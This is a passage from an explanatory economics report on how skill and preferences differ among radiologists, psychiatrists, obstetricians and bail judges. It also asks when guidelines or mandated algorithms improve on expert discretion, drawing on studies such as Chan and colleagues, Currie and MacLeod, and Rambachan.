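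The researchers then simulated giving every radiologist average skill but letting each keep their own preferences. Differences in diagnosis rates shrank by 39%, and differences in miss rates, which reflect how many sick people a radiologist sends home, shrank by 78%. When they instead gave everyone the same preferences but let each keep their own skill, differences in diagnosis rates shrank by 29% and differences in miss rates hardly changed. (These are separate simulations, so the percentages needn't add up to 100.) Preferences therefore affect diagnosis rates, but skill matters far more than preferences for miss rates.

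Skill here also includes effort, help from colleagues and how clearly the radiologist explains her findings to the physician. Preferences include anything that moves her away from the best threshold for her skill, so a radiologist who misjudges her own skill would appear to have unusual preferences.

It would help to identify skilled radiologists without studying years of their results. They tend to be older, spend more of their time on chest X-rays, and take longer to write reports, which are also shorter. Medical school rank is a poor predictor of skill. But radiologists with the same characteristics still differ a lot in skill, so a hospital that gave more freedom to everyone over 50, for example, would include many weak readers and leave out many strong ones.

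### When people rank cases differently

Differences in skill also cause problems for the "judges design", a common research method. When cases are assigned to judges quasi-randomly, economists compare defendants who faced a strict judge with those who faced a lenient one to estimate the effects of detention. This method usually relies on monotonicity, the assumption that all judges rank cases in the same order and differ only in how strict a threshold they apply. Under this assumption, a strict judge detains everyone a lenient judge would, plus some others.

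If the two radiologists in the example read the same 1,000 images, the less skilled one would make 57 more diagnoses but miss 22 more sick patients. Her colleague would therefore diagnose at least 22 patients whom she would send home, so monotonicity fails. If a researcher assumed it anyway and attributed the extra misses to the extra diagnoses, he would estimate that each additional diagnosis causes about 0.4 misses.

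When Chan and colleagues applied the standard method to the VHA data, they got the similarly absurd result that diagnosing people with pneumonia, and so giving them antibiotics, makes them more likely to return with untreated pneumonia. The usual checks would not have revealed the problem. They test whether radiologists who diagnose more patients overall also diagnose more within particular groups, such as older patients or those who arrive at night, and in all 16 tests they did. The radiologists disagreed about who was actually ill, and the recorded facts about patients don't capture who was ill well enough for such tests to detect that disagreement.

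A weaker assumption would be enough for researchers, but it also fails in the VHA data. It allows decision-makers to rank some cases differently, as long as those who diagnose more overall are, on average, more likely to diagnose each patient. This would hold if skill were unrelated to how often decision-makers diagnose, but in the VHA data the less skilled radiologists diagnose more.

*Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to these methods, accepts that weaker decision-makers' mistakes can change how they rank cases. It adds that decision-makers may also rank cases differently because they weigh several considerations differently. Without monotonicity, comparing two judges subtracts the effect of detention on people whom only the more lenient judge would detain from the effect on people whom only the stricter judge would detain, so the result may not describe either group.

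*A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) suggests a partial solution. It assumes that judges who share recorded characteristics, such as race or political party, rank defendants the same way, while judges with different characteristics may differ in skill and in how they rank defendants. Some useful estimates are still possible under this assumption. This solution would not have worked for the radiology study, though, because radiologists with similar characteristics still differed so much in skill.

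The problem also arises in bail decisions. Chan and colleagues cite Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who found that the additional defendants whom lenient judges released increased crime by about as much as if the judges had picked them at random. If lenient and strict judges differed only in their thresholds, these defendants would be the next safest, and we would expect a smaller increase in crime. So a study that uses lenient judges' records to estimate how a strict judge's detainees would have behaved has to allow for differences in skill.

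### Six policies compared

Chan and colleagues used their model to simulate 10,000 radiologists under six policies. Their index of welfare is

W = 1 − (FP + β × FN) / (FP₀ + β × FN₀),

where FP and FN are the rates of false positives and false negatives under the policy, and FP₀ and FN₀ are the rates under present practice. The index is 0 if nothing improves, 1 if nobody makes a mistake, and negative if things get worse. For society's view of how bad a miss is, they used the average radiologist's ratio of 6.71. In the table, the errors are per 100 patients who have pneumonia.

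| Policy | Sick patients missed | Healthy patients diagnosed | Welfare index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 19.4 | 126.8 | 0 |
| 1. One threshold for everyone | 20.0 | 123.2 | −0.002 |
| 2. A threshold fitted to each radiologist's skill | 19.2 | 127.1 | 0.004 |
| 3. Raise the least skilled to the 25th percentile | 17.5 | 123.9 | 0.059 |
| 4. Raise the least skilled to the 50th percentile | 15.3 | 116.9 | 0.144 |
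| 5. Raise the least skilled to the 75th percentile | 12.5 | 104.9 | 0.265 |
| 6. Two radiologists read each X-ray | 10.8 | 94.7 | 0.348 |

The first policy uses the best single threshold, chosen with full knowledge of how skill varies. It prevents 3.6 needless diagnoses and adds 0.6 misses, which count as much as 4.0 needless diagnoses, so it does slightly worse than leaving the radiologists alone. But the standard error of the index is 0.015, more than seven times the estimated loss, so we can't tell whether the true effect is a small loss or a small gain. The study gives good reason to doubt that a common threshold would help much here, and only weak evidence that it would do harm.

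Fitting the threshold to each radiologist's skill must do at least as well as present practice, because it gives everyone the best threshold for society's weights. The estimated gain is only 0.004, again with a standard error several times larger. Microeconomic Insights adds that a hospital would struggle to do this, because it usually doesn't know how skilled its radiologists are. In the model, the hospital could get the same result by telling everyone to diagnose above a 13% chance of pneumonia, because the radiologists know their own skill and would adjust for it. Real radiologists may not know how skilled they are, and the hospital couldn't easily check whether they were following the instruction.

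The policies that raise skill do much better. Bringing the weakest quarter of radiologists up to the 25th percentile of skill gains about 15 times as much as the fitted thresholds, even though everyone still chooses their own threshold. Having two radiologists read each X-ray and combine their impressions gets about 35% of the way to perfect diagnosis. The 35% is an upper limit, because the simulation assumes that the two make independent mistakes, and colleagues at the same hospital may well make the same ones. The index counts only diagnostic errors, so it leaves out the cost of training and of the second radiologist's time.

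Chan and colleagues also consider a planner who wrongly believes that all radiologists are equally skilled. She infers a single level of skill from the overall error rates and attributes any remaining differences between radiologists to their preferences. She would therefore expect a common threshold to bring a modest improvement. A hospital that tracked only how often its radiologists diagnosed pneumonia could easily make the same mistake. Their diagnosis rates would converge as the hospital intended, but outcomes would not improve.

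The comparison also depends on radiologists and society broadly agreeing about how bad a miss is. For any social ratio between 5.60 and 7.91, bringing the weakest quarter up to the 25th percentile beats a common threshold. But in the extreme case where society doesn't mind misses at all, the best policy is to diagnose nobody. A common threshold could bring that about, while better training would achieve nothing. Less extreme disagreements are easier to imagine, for instance if a health authority worried much more than radiologists do about antibiotic resistance. A common threshold might also do better in a profession whose members disagreed more among themselves. The radiologists' preferences were fairly similar, so there was little to gain from making them uniform.

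### From a threshold to a mandate

None of these policies involves an algorithm, so the study can't show how radiologists would use one. Studies of radiologists working with AI address that question directly.

*Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) applies the same distinction between skill and preferences to physicians who must decide on treatment before test results arrive, and adds machine predictions of the patients' risk. The test results later show who was ill, whether or not the physician treated them, so the researchers could measure skill without random assignment. They could also measure separately how well physicians use what they know about the patient and how well they use clinical signs. The machine's predictions were about right for each physician's patients, which suggests that physicians were not choosing whom to test based on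 information the algorithm couldn't capture.

In the two-reader example, a mandate to follow software can improve welfare slightly, even though imposing any common diagnosis rate would reduce it. Suppose the software separates sick and healthy patients by 1.5 on the scale, halfway between the two readers, and the hospital sets its cutoff at the best point. The software's cost is then 0.349 per patient, compared with an average of 0.359 for the readers if they have equal caseloads and decide without it. Under the mandate, the cost for the skilled reader's patients would rise from 0.245 to 0.349, but the other reader's patients would gain slightly more than these patients lose. If the hospital could identify the skilled reader and exempted only that reader, the average cost would fall to 0.297.

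## Why skilled doctors may need more options

A doctor who treats depression chooses among dozens of drugs, sees how the patient responds and can then try another, whereas a radiologist reads each X-ray once and chooses between two answers. A strict rule about which drug to use may therefore stop the doctor from finding out what works for a particular patient. *Understanding Doctor Decision Making* (Currie and MacLeod, 2018) examines which doctors make good use of the freedom to try different drugs. The final version, published in 2020, is one of the three studies that Angelova and colleagues cite for their remark about strict guidelines.

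During the study period, US doctors could choose from 33 antidepressant molecules (active ingredients). None is best for everyone, and a patient's sex or physical health does little to predict which will work, so doctors have to use trial and error. It is also hard to tell whether a drug has worked. In clinical trials, sertraline (Zoloft), the most widely prescribed antidepressant, lowered patients' scores on a standard depression scale by an average of 9.9 points, compared with 8 points for a placebo. A patient who feels better after a month on sertraline might therefore have felt almost as well on a placebo.

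### Measuring variety and skill

Currie and MacLeod used insurance claims from Blue Cross Blue Shield, a group of US health insurers. Their sample was 450,802 adults who took antidepressants at some point between January 2013 and September 2016. They followed each patient for about a year on average. Most doctors also see patients with other insurance, so the researchers measured each doctor's overall prescribing habits using a separate database of pharmacy sales.

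They measured the variety of a doctor's prescribing with an entropy score. If p₁ is the share of her antidepressant prescriptions that goes to the first drug, p₂ the share that goes to the second, and so on, the score is

[p₁ ln(1/p₁) + p₂ ln(1/p₂) + … + p₃₃ ln(1/p₃₃)] / ln 33.

A doctor who always prescribes the same drug scores 0, and one who uses all 33 drugs equally scores 1. Most doctors score between 0.5, equivalent to dividing prescriptions equally among about six drugs, and 0.75, equivalent to dividing them equally among about 14.

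The researchers had no direct measure of skill, so they assumed that psychiatrists treat depression better than general practitioners (GPs), who write most of the prescriptions. They compared the 82,810 patients who saw a psychiatrist at some point with the 367,992 who never did. This measure is much cruder than the one Chan and colleagues built for radiologists. It groups patients rather than doctors, so a patient in the "skilled" group may have received many prescriptions from a GP.

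Currie and MacLeod also checked whether drug changes violated professional guidelines. The American Psychiatric Association lists the drugs that suit most patients, leaving out two that made up nearly 18% of the market in 2014. The Canadian guideline advises doctors to switch to a more effective drug if the first one fails. The British one recommends starting with a drug from the same class as sertraline and then considering a different class. All three urge caution about combining antidepressants because few trials have tested combinations. These guidelines are loose because they rule out some choices but leave the doctor several others.

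### What a doctor learns from a trial

Currie and MacLeod model the doctor's problem as a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and doesn't know how well each one pays. He can keep playing the machine that looks best so far or try another that might be better. In their model, doctors also differ in how accurately they can see a treatment's results.

Suppose a doctor will treat a patient for two periods that matter equally. Drug A lowers depression scores by 10 points on average, and responses vary little between patients (the standard deviation is 2). Drug B lowers them by only 9 points on average, but responses vary widely (the standard deviation is 6). If the doctor starts with B, she expects one point less improvement in the first period. But she may discover that this patient responds unusually well to B and should stay on it. If not, she can switch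 to A.

How much she learns depends on how well she can judge the patient's improvement. If σ is the standard deviation of the drug's effect and s is the standard deviation of her error, she should revise her estimate as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + σ² / (σ² + s²) × (improvement she sees − old estimate).

Say the patient seems to improve by 19 points on B, which is 10 more than expected. A skilled doctor with an s of 3 raises her estimate from 9 to 17 and keeps the patient on B. A less skilled doctor with an s of 15 raises hers only to about 10.4, because most of the apparent improvement is probably her own error. The table shows the total improvement each doctor can expect over the two periods. (The drugs and the figures are invented.)

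| Doctor's error in judging improvement | Start with A | Start with B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 20.9 |
| 3 points | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| 15 points | 20.0 | 19.5 |

In this model, the skilled doctor should start with B and the less skilled one with A, even though the patient is the same and both doctors have read the same research. If a guideline made everyone start with A, the skilled doctor's patient would lose about 0.6 points, while the other doctor's patient would lose nothing.

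With many drugs and many months of treatment, nobody could work out the best plan during an appointment. Currie and MacLeod therefore assume that doctors use a shortcut. A doctor gives each drug a value of μ + zσ, where μ is the effect she expects and σ is her uncertainty about it, and prescribes the drug with the highest value. A cautious doctor sets z at 0 and always picks the drug with the best expected result. A more experimental doctor might set z at 1.64, judging each drug by a result it has only a 5% chance of beating. In the example, she would value A at 13.3 and B at 18.8, and so try B. Her uncertainty about a drug shrinks as she learns about it, and faster if she is skilled.

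### What happened to the patients

The main outcome was whether a patient visited an emergency department or stayed in hospital with a mental health problem. About 1% of patients did so in an average month. Because some patients are sicker than others, Currie and MacLeod compared each patient's results under different doctors.

Among patients who saw a psychiatrist at some point, moving to a doctor whose variety score was 0.25 higher was associated with a 14.7% lower chance of such a visit, or about 2.5 fewer patients per 1,000 each month. The chance of an emergency visit or hospital stay for any reason was 10.2% lower. A difference of 0.25 is large, since most doctors' scores fall within a range of that width.

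Patients who never saw a psychiatrist got no such benefit. The same move was associated with a 9.7% higher chance of a mental health visit but no change in visits overall, which may only mean that mental health problems were recorded more often. These patients' costs were about 4.5% lower, but they did not go to hospital less often, so Currie and MacLeod think the GPs who used more drugs were simply cheaper.

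Patients in both groups had worse outcomes when their treatment broke the guidelines. Those whose change of drug went against the US guideline were 20% more likely to have a mental health visit and 13% more likely to have any visit, and their costs were about 28% higher. Patients given drug combinations were also 20% more likely to have a mental health visit, and their costs were about 51% higher. Two drugs usually cost more than one, but non-drug costs were also 36% higher. Changes that went against the British guideline were rare, and emergency visits did not clearly increase afterward.

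### Could differences between patients explain this?

Sicker patients tend to see doctors who prescribe a wider variety of drugs. When Currie and MacLeod compared different patients, greater variety went with more mental health visits, even among those who saw psychiatrists. It went with fewer visits when they compared the same patient at different times. This method removes lasting differences between patients, but not the effect of a patient getting better or worse.

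Patients often move to a specialist as they get worse. That would make doctors with varied prescribing look less effective than they are, so the true benefit of variety could be larger than the estimate. But patients may also change doctors after a crisis, and the new doctor then gets credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. Currie and MacLeod reply that this should have produced the same pattern among patients who never saw a psychiatrist, and it didn't. That is some evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because patients in the psychiatrist group had more than twice as many mental health visits and so may have had more crises to recover from. Some of them also moved from a GP to a psychiatrist, who may have helped them in ways unrelated to prescribing a wider range of drugs.

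The pharmacy data do not identify patients either, so a high variety score could belong to a doctor who tries several drugs on each patient, as in the bandit model, or to one who recognises from the start that different patients need different drugs. Both could be skilled, but only the first is experimenting. The results therefore fit the model but do not show that doctors learned by trying different drugs.

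The link between breaking guidelines and worse outcomes is even harder to interpret, because doctors are more likely to add a second drug when a patient is deteriorating, and such a patient is more likely to end up in hospital whatever the doctor does. Drug combinations were associated with 11 extra mental health visits per 1,000 patients a month when the researchers compared different patients, but only 2 when they compared each patient with themselves over time. Most of the original difference therefore came from which patients received combinations, and some of the rest may have come from doctors adding drugs when patients were getting worse.

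Cuddy and Currie (2026), in *Rules versus Discretion*, address this problem more directly by studying adolescents' first treatment for mental illness. They sort prescriptions into those that follow US Food and Drug Administration guidelines, those that follow only the looser guidelines of professional societies, and "red-flag" prescriptions that follow neither. Red-flag prescribing increased self-harm, emergency visits and costs over the next two years. An earlier version of the paper used a broader definition of a red-flag drug. Its 2021 NBER summary, *Treatment That Follows Guidelines Improves Outcomes in Adolescent Mental Illness*, reports that 46% of the adolescents who received medication got a red-flag drug. Estimated costs for those who did were more than double those for other patients.

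Cuddy and Currie used differences in local prescribing habits to separate the effect of the drugs from the effect of being sicker. Two similar teenagers may receive different drugs because doctors in their areas tend to treat such patients differently. The comparison is fair if areas where red-flag prescribing is common don't also provide worse care in other ways, for example by having fewer therapists. That is a strong assumption, but the method still improves on following patients as they change drugs, because a patient's sudden deterioration doesn't change the habits of all the doctors nearby.

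### Fewer options, better results

Currie and MacLeod also used their model to simulate a guideline that takes options away by banning doctors from prescribing two drugs together. They created six types of doctor, with low, medium or high skill and either a cautious or an experimental approach. Each type treated the same 300 patients for 36 months, and all the doctors started with accurate information about the average effects of 11 common drugs. Without the guideline, they could prescribe any one of these drugs or any of the 55 possible pairs.

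In the simulation, the effect of a pair of drugs was set at 0.6 times the sum of their separate effects, so two equally good drugs worked 20% better together than either did alone. A patient's best treatment was therefore more likely to be a pair than a single drug. Even so, patients did better over the 36 months when doctors followed the guideline. Doctors with more options searched for longer, and their patients took more unsuitable treatments.

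The guideline helped most when unskilled doctors liked to experiment, because it limited what they could try. It also helped a lot when skilled doctors were too cautious and might otherwise have settled for a poor treatment early. With unlimited time, removing options would make patients worse off, because skilled doctors would eventually find the good drug pairs. The guideline's benefit therefore depends on how long treatment lasts, and on assumptions about drug combinations that trials have hardly tested.

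The model also doesn't easily explain why variety didn't benefit patients who saw only less skilled doctors. Currie and MacLeod suggest that real doctors may start with mistaken beliefs about the drugs, whereas the simulated doctors were all well informed. This matters for policy because a list of recommended drugs can correct mistaken beliefs, but it can't help a doctor judge whether a patient is improving.

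### Loose limits and strict ones

Currie and MacLeod conclude that doctors should have freedom "within well defined boundaries". This seems a sensible reading of their results, but they didn't test it directly. They estimated the effects of variety and of breaking guidelines separately, so we don't know how much skilled doctors' patients gain from variety that stays within the guidelines. The two measures also overlap, because some doctors score high on variety partly because they prescribe drugs that the US guideline leaves out.

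The study only partly supports the claim that strict guidelines can reduce welfare, and it gives stronger evidence in favor of restricting doctors to a list of options. In the bandit model, a rule that named one drug for everybody could harm the patients of skilled doctors, and the results for patients who saw psychiatrists are consistent with that. But none of the guidelines in the study was that strict. The ones it examined seem to have helped the patients of both skilled and unskilled doctors, and the simulated guideline improved results even though it banned many of the best treatments.

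It also doesn't involve an algorithm. A mandatory algorithm needn't prescribe the same drug to everyone, since it could plan a series of trials for each patient. Currie and MacLeod in fact adapted their doctors' shortcut from computer science. But the algorithm would still need someone to report whether the patient had improved. If the doctor's reports were unreliable, the algorithm would have to experiment less, as the doctor should when choosing drugs herself.

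In their review *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes*, Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2024) point out that guidelines vary widely. One might tell doctors to give beta blockers to every heart failure patient unless there is a specific reason not to, while another might only advise against prescribing several psychiatric drugs at once. They found little research on which form is best for society. Cuddy and Currie's results don't settle this, because the harm they report comes from prescribing outside even the looser guidelines.

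The review also gives an example of doctors treating a simple cutoff as a strict rule. Newborns who weigh less than 1,500 grams count as having "very low birth weight". Babies just below the cutoff receive more care, and are more likely to survive, than babies just above it. Some of the slightly heavier babies probably needed the extra care too, for instance because their lungs were underdeveloped. A rule that used more facts about each baby could avoid some of these mistakes without giving doctors more freedom.

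### Caesareans and the case for a formula

Before studying depression, Currie and MacLeod studied a decision with only two options, whether or not to perform a caesarean. *Diagnosing Expertise* (2014, final version 2017) examined births in New Jersey between 1997 and 2006. They fitted a formula that predicted a woman's chance of having a caesarean from recorded risk factors, such as a breech baby. They then measured each doctor's diagnostic skill by how steeply the doctor's caesarean rate rose with that predicted chance.

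Currie and colleagues explain the idea using true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR). Among women with the same recorded risk factors,

caesarean rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × share of women who need one.

The slope is the difference between the two rates. For the hypothetical radiologists in this report's first table, it would be 0.7 for reader A and 0.5 for reader B, whichever threshold they used.

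If a doctor's diagnostic skill rose by one standard deviation, caesareans would fall by 15.5% among the half of women at lower risk and rise by 5.5% among the half at higher risk. Bad outcomes for mothers or babies would fall by 15.3% in the lower-risk half and 9.1% in the higher-risk half. Currie's later lecture slides, *Empirical Approaches to Physician Decision Making in Economics*, put the fall in caesareans at about 15% and the rise at about 10%. Women choose their own doctors, so the researchers based their estimates on the average skill of doctors in each woman's area. This works if women in areas with better doctors don't differ in unmeasured ways that affect their births.

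A single target rate for caesareans doesn't account for differences in doctors' diagnostic or surgical skill. In January 2014, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, introduced a measure to encourage fewer caesareans among certain first-time mothers. Currie and MacLeod warned that outcomes could get worse if skilled diagnosticians responded by cutting their rates for all patients, because some high-risk women would then not get an operation they needed. They also found that better surgeons do more caesareans on all kinds of patients, since the operation is safer when they perform it.

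A mandate based on a formula could move caesareans from women who don't need them to women who do, and need not cut everyone's rate. Doctors whose decisions followed the recorded risk factors more closely had healthier patients, which is a reason to use a formula. Currie and MacLeod suggest computer-aided diagnosis, or requiring doctors to seek approval before they schedule a caesarean for a woman with no risk factors.

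But their formula reflects what New Jersey doctors usually did, and usual practice can be wrong. In a study of heart attacks in Florida, Currie and two colleagues built a similar index from the decisions of doctors at teaching hospitals. When a doctor responded less to the index, patients it rated as good candidates for an invasive procedure were about 50% more likely to die in hospital, while those it rated as poor candidates were about 25% less likely to die. The doctors at teaching hospitals had put too much weight on age, and a mandate to follow the index would have spread that mistake to other doctors.

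The slope also doesn't show whether a skilled doctor weighs the recorded facts well, as a formula could, or has private information that would go unused under a mandate.

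## Telling prediction mistakes from private information

Economists have studied New York City's bail courts to find out whether judges who depart from a formula are making mistakes or using private information. Judges there are asked to consider only the risk that a released defendant will fail to appear in court.

### The case for replacing judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, made the best-known case for letting an algorithm take these decisions. They trained one on New York cases from 2008 to 2013 to predict what each defendant would do if released, using only facts that judges had at the bail hearing. The algorithm consisted of gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds together many small flowcharts, each of which reduces the remaining errors. In one simulation, choosing whom to release by predicted risk cut crime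 by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. (Crime here includes missing a court date.)

In an earlier version of the study, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) reported similar results in a national dataset. They also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded from it that a key problem was judges treating noise as a sign of risk.

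Such simulations have the selective labels problem, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges jailed. For example, if a judge jailed people because they told her they were about to leave the state, the algorithm could perform much better in a simulation than in court.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by starting with the people whom lenient judges released. The researchers could let the algorithm choose which of these people to jail until its release rate matched a strict judge's, and then compare the algorithm with the judge. This requires no guesses about defendants whom judges jailed, because the algorithm only chooses among people whom a judge released.

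But the comparison pools judges, so it can't identify which of them make mistakes. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, set out to test each judge separately. In an earlier draft, Rambachan (2022) argued that the pooled comparison reveals mistakes only if all judges have the same preferences and the same private information, and if their preferences don't depend on who the defendant is. A judge who is more lenient with teenagers would violate the last assumption without misjudging risk.

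### Choices that no preferences could explain

Rambachan asked whether any combination of preferences and private information could make a judge's choices reasonable. Economists call this a revealed-preference test because they use it to infer what a person could have wanted from what she chose.

Suppose a judge estimates each defendant's chance of missing court from the file and from anything she notices in the courtroom, then releases people below her threshold and detains people above it. Her estimates must be right on average, though they can be imprecise.

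If this describes the judge, everyone she releases has a chance of missing court at or below her threshold, and everyone she detains has a chance at or above it. Averages must follow the same order. So for any two groups of defendants to whom she applies the same threshold,

miss rate of those released in one group ≤ threshold ≤ miss rate of those detained in the other.

If the two rates are in the wrong order, she has misranked the defendants, and Rambachan counts this as a systematic prediction mistake. He also proves that if the rates are never in the wrong order, some set of preferences and private information would explain all her decisions.

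A researcher cannot detect a judge's prediction mistakes without making some assumptions. If the judge's threshold may differ for every combination of recorded facts, the researcher has no groups with a shared threshold to compare. And if detained defendants could have behaved in any way, the judge may have jailed only people who would have missed court. Rambachan therefore lets only a few facts, such as race and age, affect the threshold. Other facts, such as a history of missed hearings, may affect only the judge's estimate of the risk. He also uses quasi-random assignment to limit how badly the detained defendants could have behaved.

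### A judge whom nothing excuses

Here are invented figures for a judge who hears 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 high-risk defendants, and for a more lenient colleague who hears 1,000 low-risk defendants. All the defendants are the same race and age.

| Cases | Released | Released and missed court | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, the judge | 800 | 40 | 200 |
| Low-risk, her lenient colleague | 950 | 50 | 50 |
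| High-risk, the judge | 500 | 200 | 500 |

Because assignment is as good as random, each judge's 1,000 defendants include about the same number of low-risk people who would miss court if released. The colleague released 50 such people and detained 50 low-risk defendants, so the number is at most 100. Of the low-risk defendants the judge released, 40 missed court, so at most 60 of the 200 she detained would have missed it, or 30%. Yet 40% of the high-risk defendants she released missed court.

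Her threshold would have to be 30% or lower to justify detaining the low-risk defendants and at least 40% to justify releasing the high-risk ones, so no threshold justifies both, however much or little she minds putting people in jail. If she had detained 100 of the high-risk people she released, and released 100 of the low-risk people she detained, picking both at random, she would have prevented about 40 missed hearings and caused at most about 30. The same number of people would have been in jail, but at least ten fewer of them would have come to court if released.

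Private information doesn't justify her decisions, because anything she noticed in the courtroom had already influenced whom she released, and 40% of the high-risk people she released still missed court. The 30% limit also favors her, because it assumes every low-risk person her colleague detained would have missed court.

This calculation allows the two judges to rank defendants differently, so it avoids the monotonicity assumption that failed for the radiologists. It also doesn't extrapolate to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. But it does assume that the two judges see similar defendants. New York assigns bail judges to shifts by a rotating calendar, and Rambachan compared cases within the same courtroom, shift, weekday, month and year. He found no clear difference overall between the defendants of lenient and strict judges, but he did find one among young black defendants.

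### Five of the 25 busiest judges

Rambachan tested the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, at least 5,000 each and 243,118 in total. Dividing a larger sample of 569,256 cases by every recorded fact would have left about four cases in each group, far too few to compare. So he trained an algorithm on defendants whom other judges had released, and used it to sort the 25 judges' defendants into ten groups by predicted risk.

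| Facts that may affect the judge's threshold | Judges who fail, each tested alone | Judges who fail after correction for chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction is necessary because a few of the 25 judges might fail the test by chance. The published abstract gives the result as "at least 20% of judges", which in the draft means five of the 25 busiest judges. More of them may have made mistakes that the test missed.

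The share of judges who fail also depends on what we think they were trying to prevent. The draft's main outcome is a missed court date, whereas the published abstract refers to "misconduct risk". Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) tried several outcomes in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. At least 64% of the judges failed when a new arrest counted the same as a missed court date, and at least 20% failed when judges could weigh missed court dates, non-violent crime and violent crime separately.

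Where the data were informative enough to show the direction of the judges' mistakes, the judges underreacted to risk, acting as if defendants differed less in risk than they really did. Suppose the safest tenth of defendants have a 5% chance of missing court and the riskiest tenth have a 50% chance. Their odds are 1 to 19 and 1 to 1, so the riskiest group's odds are 19 times as high. A judge who acts as if the chances are 10% and 40% treats the riskiest group's odds as only six times as high. She will jail too many of the safest defendants and release too many of the riskiest.

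Rambachan and Ludwig also found that, for every judge who failed when tested individually, the largest misranking involved the safest or riskiest 20% of defendants. The largest misranking involved black defendants for nine of the 12 judges who failed when race and age could affect the threshold, and for 13 of the 14 who failed when race and a felony charge could. Every judge passed when the test covered only the middle 60% of defendants.

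One measure of how common the mistakes were is the smallest share of a judge's cases that must be set aside before some preferences could explain the rest. Among the judges who failed, the median share was 31% if race and age could affect the threshold, with a range of 6% to 42%. If race and felony charges could affect it instead, the median was 24%. These are shares of the failing judges' cases, so they don't mean that judges misjudged a quarter or a third of all defendants in New York.

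The estimate of how much harm the mistakes do is harder to believe. Rambachan and Ludwig estimate that, for the median failing judge, correcting them would be worth as much as lowering the share of released defendants who miss court by about 10 percentage points. Only 14.6% of the defendants whom the 25 judges released missed court, so better predictions would have to be worth as much as preventing two-thirds of those cases. An algorithm that is only moderately accurate could hardly achieve that, so the figure is best treated as a rough conversion from the judges' estimated preferences.

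### What passing and failing mean

Passing the test doesn't prove that a judge predicts well. Suppose the most lenient colleague in the example had released only 850 of his 1,000 low-risk defendants, 42 of whom missed court. Up to 192 of the 1,000 might then have missed court if all had been released. By the same arithmetic, up to 152 of the judge's 200 low-risk detainees, or 76%, might have done so. She would pass with the same decisions, because we could no longer rule out that she knew something about the people she jailed. A judge may also pass because she heard too few cases for the pattern to be clear, or because her mistakes fall within one of the ten risk groups.

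Passing also doesn't mean that her aims are acceptable. The test counts a judge as rational even if she thinks one missed hearing is as bad as jailing 50 harmless people. A pass shows neither that the gain g from letting a person override the algorithm is positive nor that she has private information worth protecting.

Failing the test is stronger evidence, but that depends on the researchers having correctly guessed which facts can affect a judge's preferences. Rambachan and Ludwig give family circumstances as an example. Suppose a judge learns in court that a defendant is the only carer for two small children. This may make the defendant more likely to miss a hearing but also make detention more harmful, so the judge releases the defendant despite the risk. If there are many such cases, the judge will appear to misrank defendants when she has deliberately applied a different threshold.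 The same problem arises if she is more lenient for some other reason the researchers haven't allowed for.

A judge who fails the test may also have useful private information about some defendants. The test shows that she could improve some of her decisions, but not that an algorithm would improve all of them. Rambachan's simulations of automation address that question.

### Which decisions to automate

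How well automation does depends on how bad society thinks it is to jail someone who would have come to court, compared with releasing someone who doesn't. If k is the first harm divided by the second, then detention is right, by the same reasoning as for Manski's ideal doctor, when the chance of missing court is above k / (1 + k). If jailing someone who would have come is half as bad as a missed hearing, the cutoff is one-third. Rambachan tried many values of k and gave the algorithm a new cutoff for each.

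He couldn't calculate welfare exactly because nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. Instead, he estimated a 95% confidence interval for welfare under the judge's decisions and another under the algorithm, and compared their lower ends. The results below, from the 2022 draft, are therefore about worst-case welfare.

| Judges | Cases the algorithm decides | Worst-case welfare compared with the judges' own decisions |
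|---|---|---|
| With detectable mistakes | Only the two safest and two riskiest tenths | No worse for any k, and up to 20% better for some |
| With detectable mistakes | All | Better for most values of k, but no better or worse for k between 0.3 and 0.8 |
| Without detectable mistakes | All | Worse for a range of values of k |

The gain of up to 20% applies only to some values of k, and only when the algorithm takes over the extreme cases of judges who failed the test. Rambachan says that automating decisions where a person makes systematic mistakes can be "a free lunch". But replacing judges in every case reduced worst-case welfare by up to 25% for some values of k.

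Fully automating the decisions of the judges who failed corrects their mistakes about the safest and riskiest defendants and replaces their preferences with society's, but it also discards whatever they know about the defendants in the middle. When k was between 0.3 and 0.8, the algorithm released about as many people as the judges did, which suggests that the judges' preferences were already close to society's. Replacing those preferences would then gain little, and the loss of information could outweigh the benefit of correcting mistakes.

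Values of k between 0.3 and 0.8 mean detaining anyone whose chance of missing court is above a cutoff of between 23% and 44%. Many people would say that jailing a harmless person is worse than a missed hearing, which puts k above 1, outside the range where full automation did badly. But automation's advantage when k is above 1 may come partly from releasing more or fewer people than the judges do, so it is weak evidence that the algorithm predicts better. A court could get some of the same benefit by asking judges to change their thresholds.

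Among judges who passed the test, full automation sometimes reduced worst-case welfare too. Rambachan suggests that for those values of k, the judges' aims were close enough to society's that their private information made their decisions better than the algorithm's. This supports the claim that a mandate can do harm more directly than the studies of radiologists and antidepressants do.

This evidence is still indirect. Comparing two worst cases doesn't show which rule would have done better, since the detained defendants may have been much safer or riskier than assumed in either worst case. Rambachan also used the same judges' cases to find where their mistakes were and to measure the gain from correcting them, which may make partial automation look somewhat better than it would be with new cases. And the judges had never seen this algorithm's predictions, because the researchers built it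 afterwards. If they had, some might have corrected their own mistakes about the safest and riskiest defendants, and a mandate would then have gained less.

Rambachan and Ludwig stress that judges make the final decision in practice, and call their comparison with perfect compliance a "thought exercise". New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so judges there may now make different mistakes.

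### Testing for heart attacks

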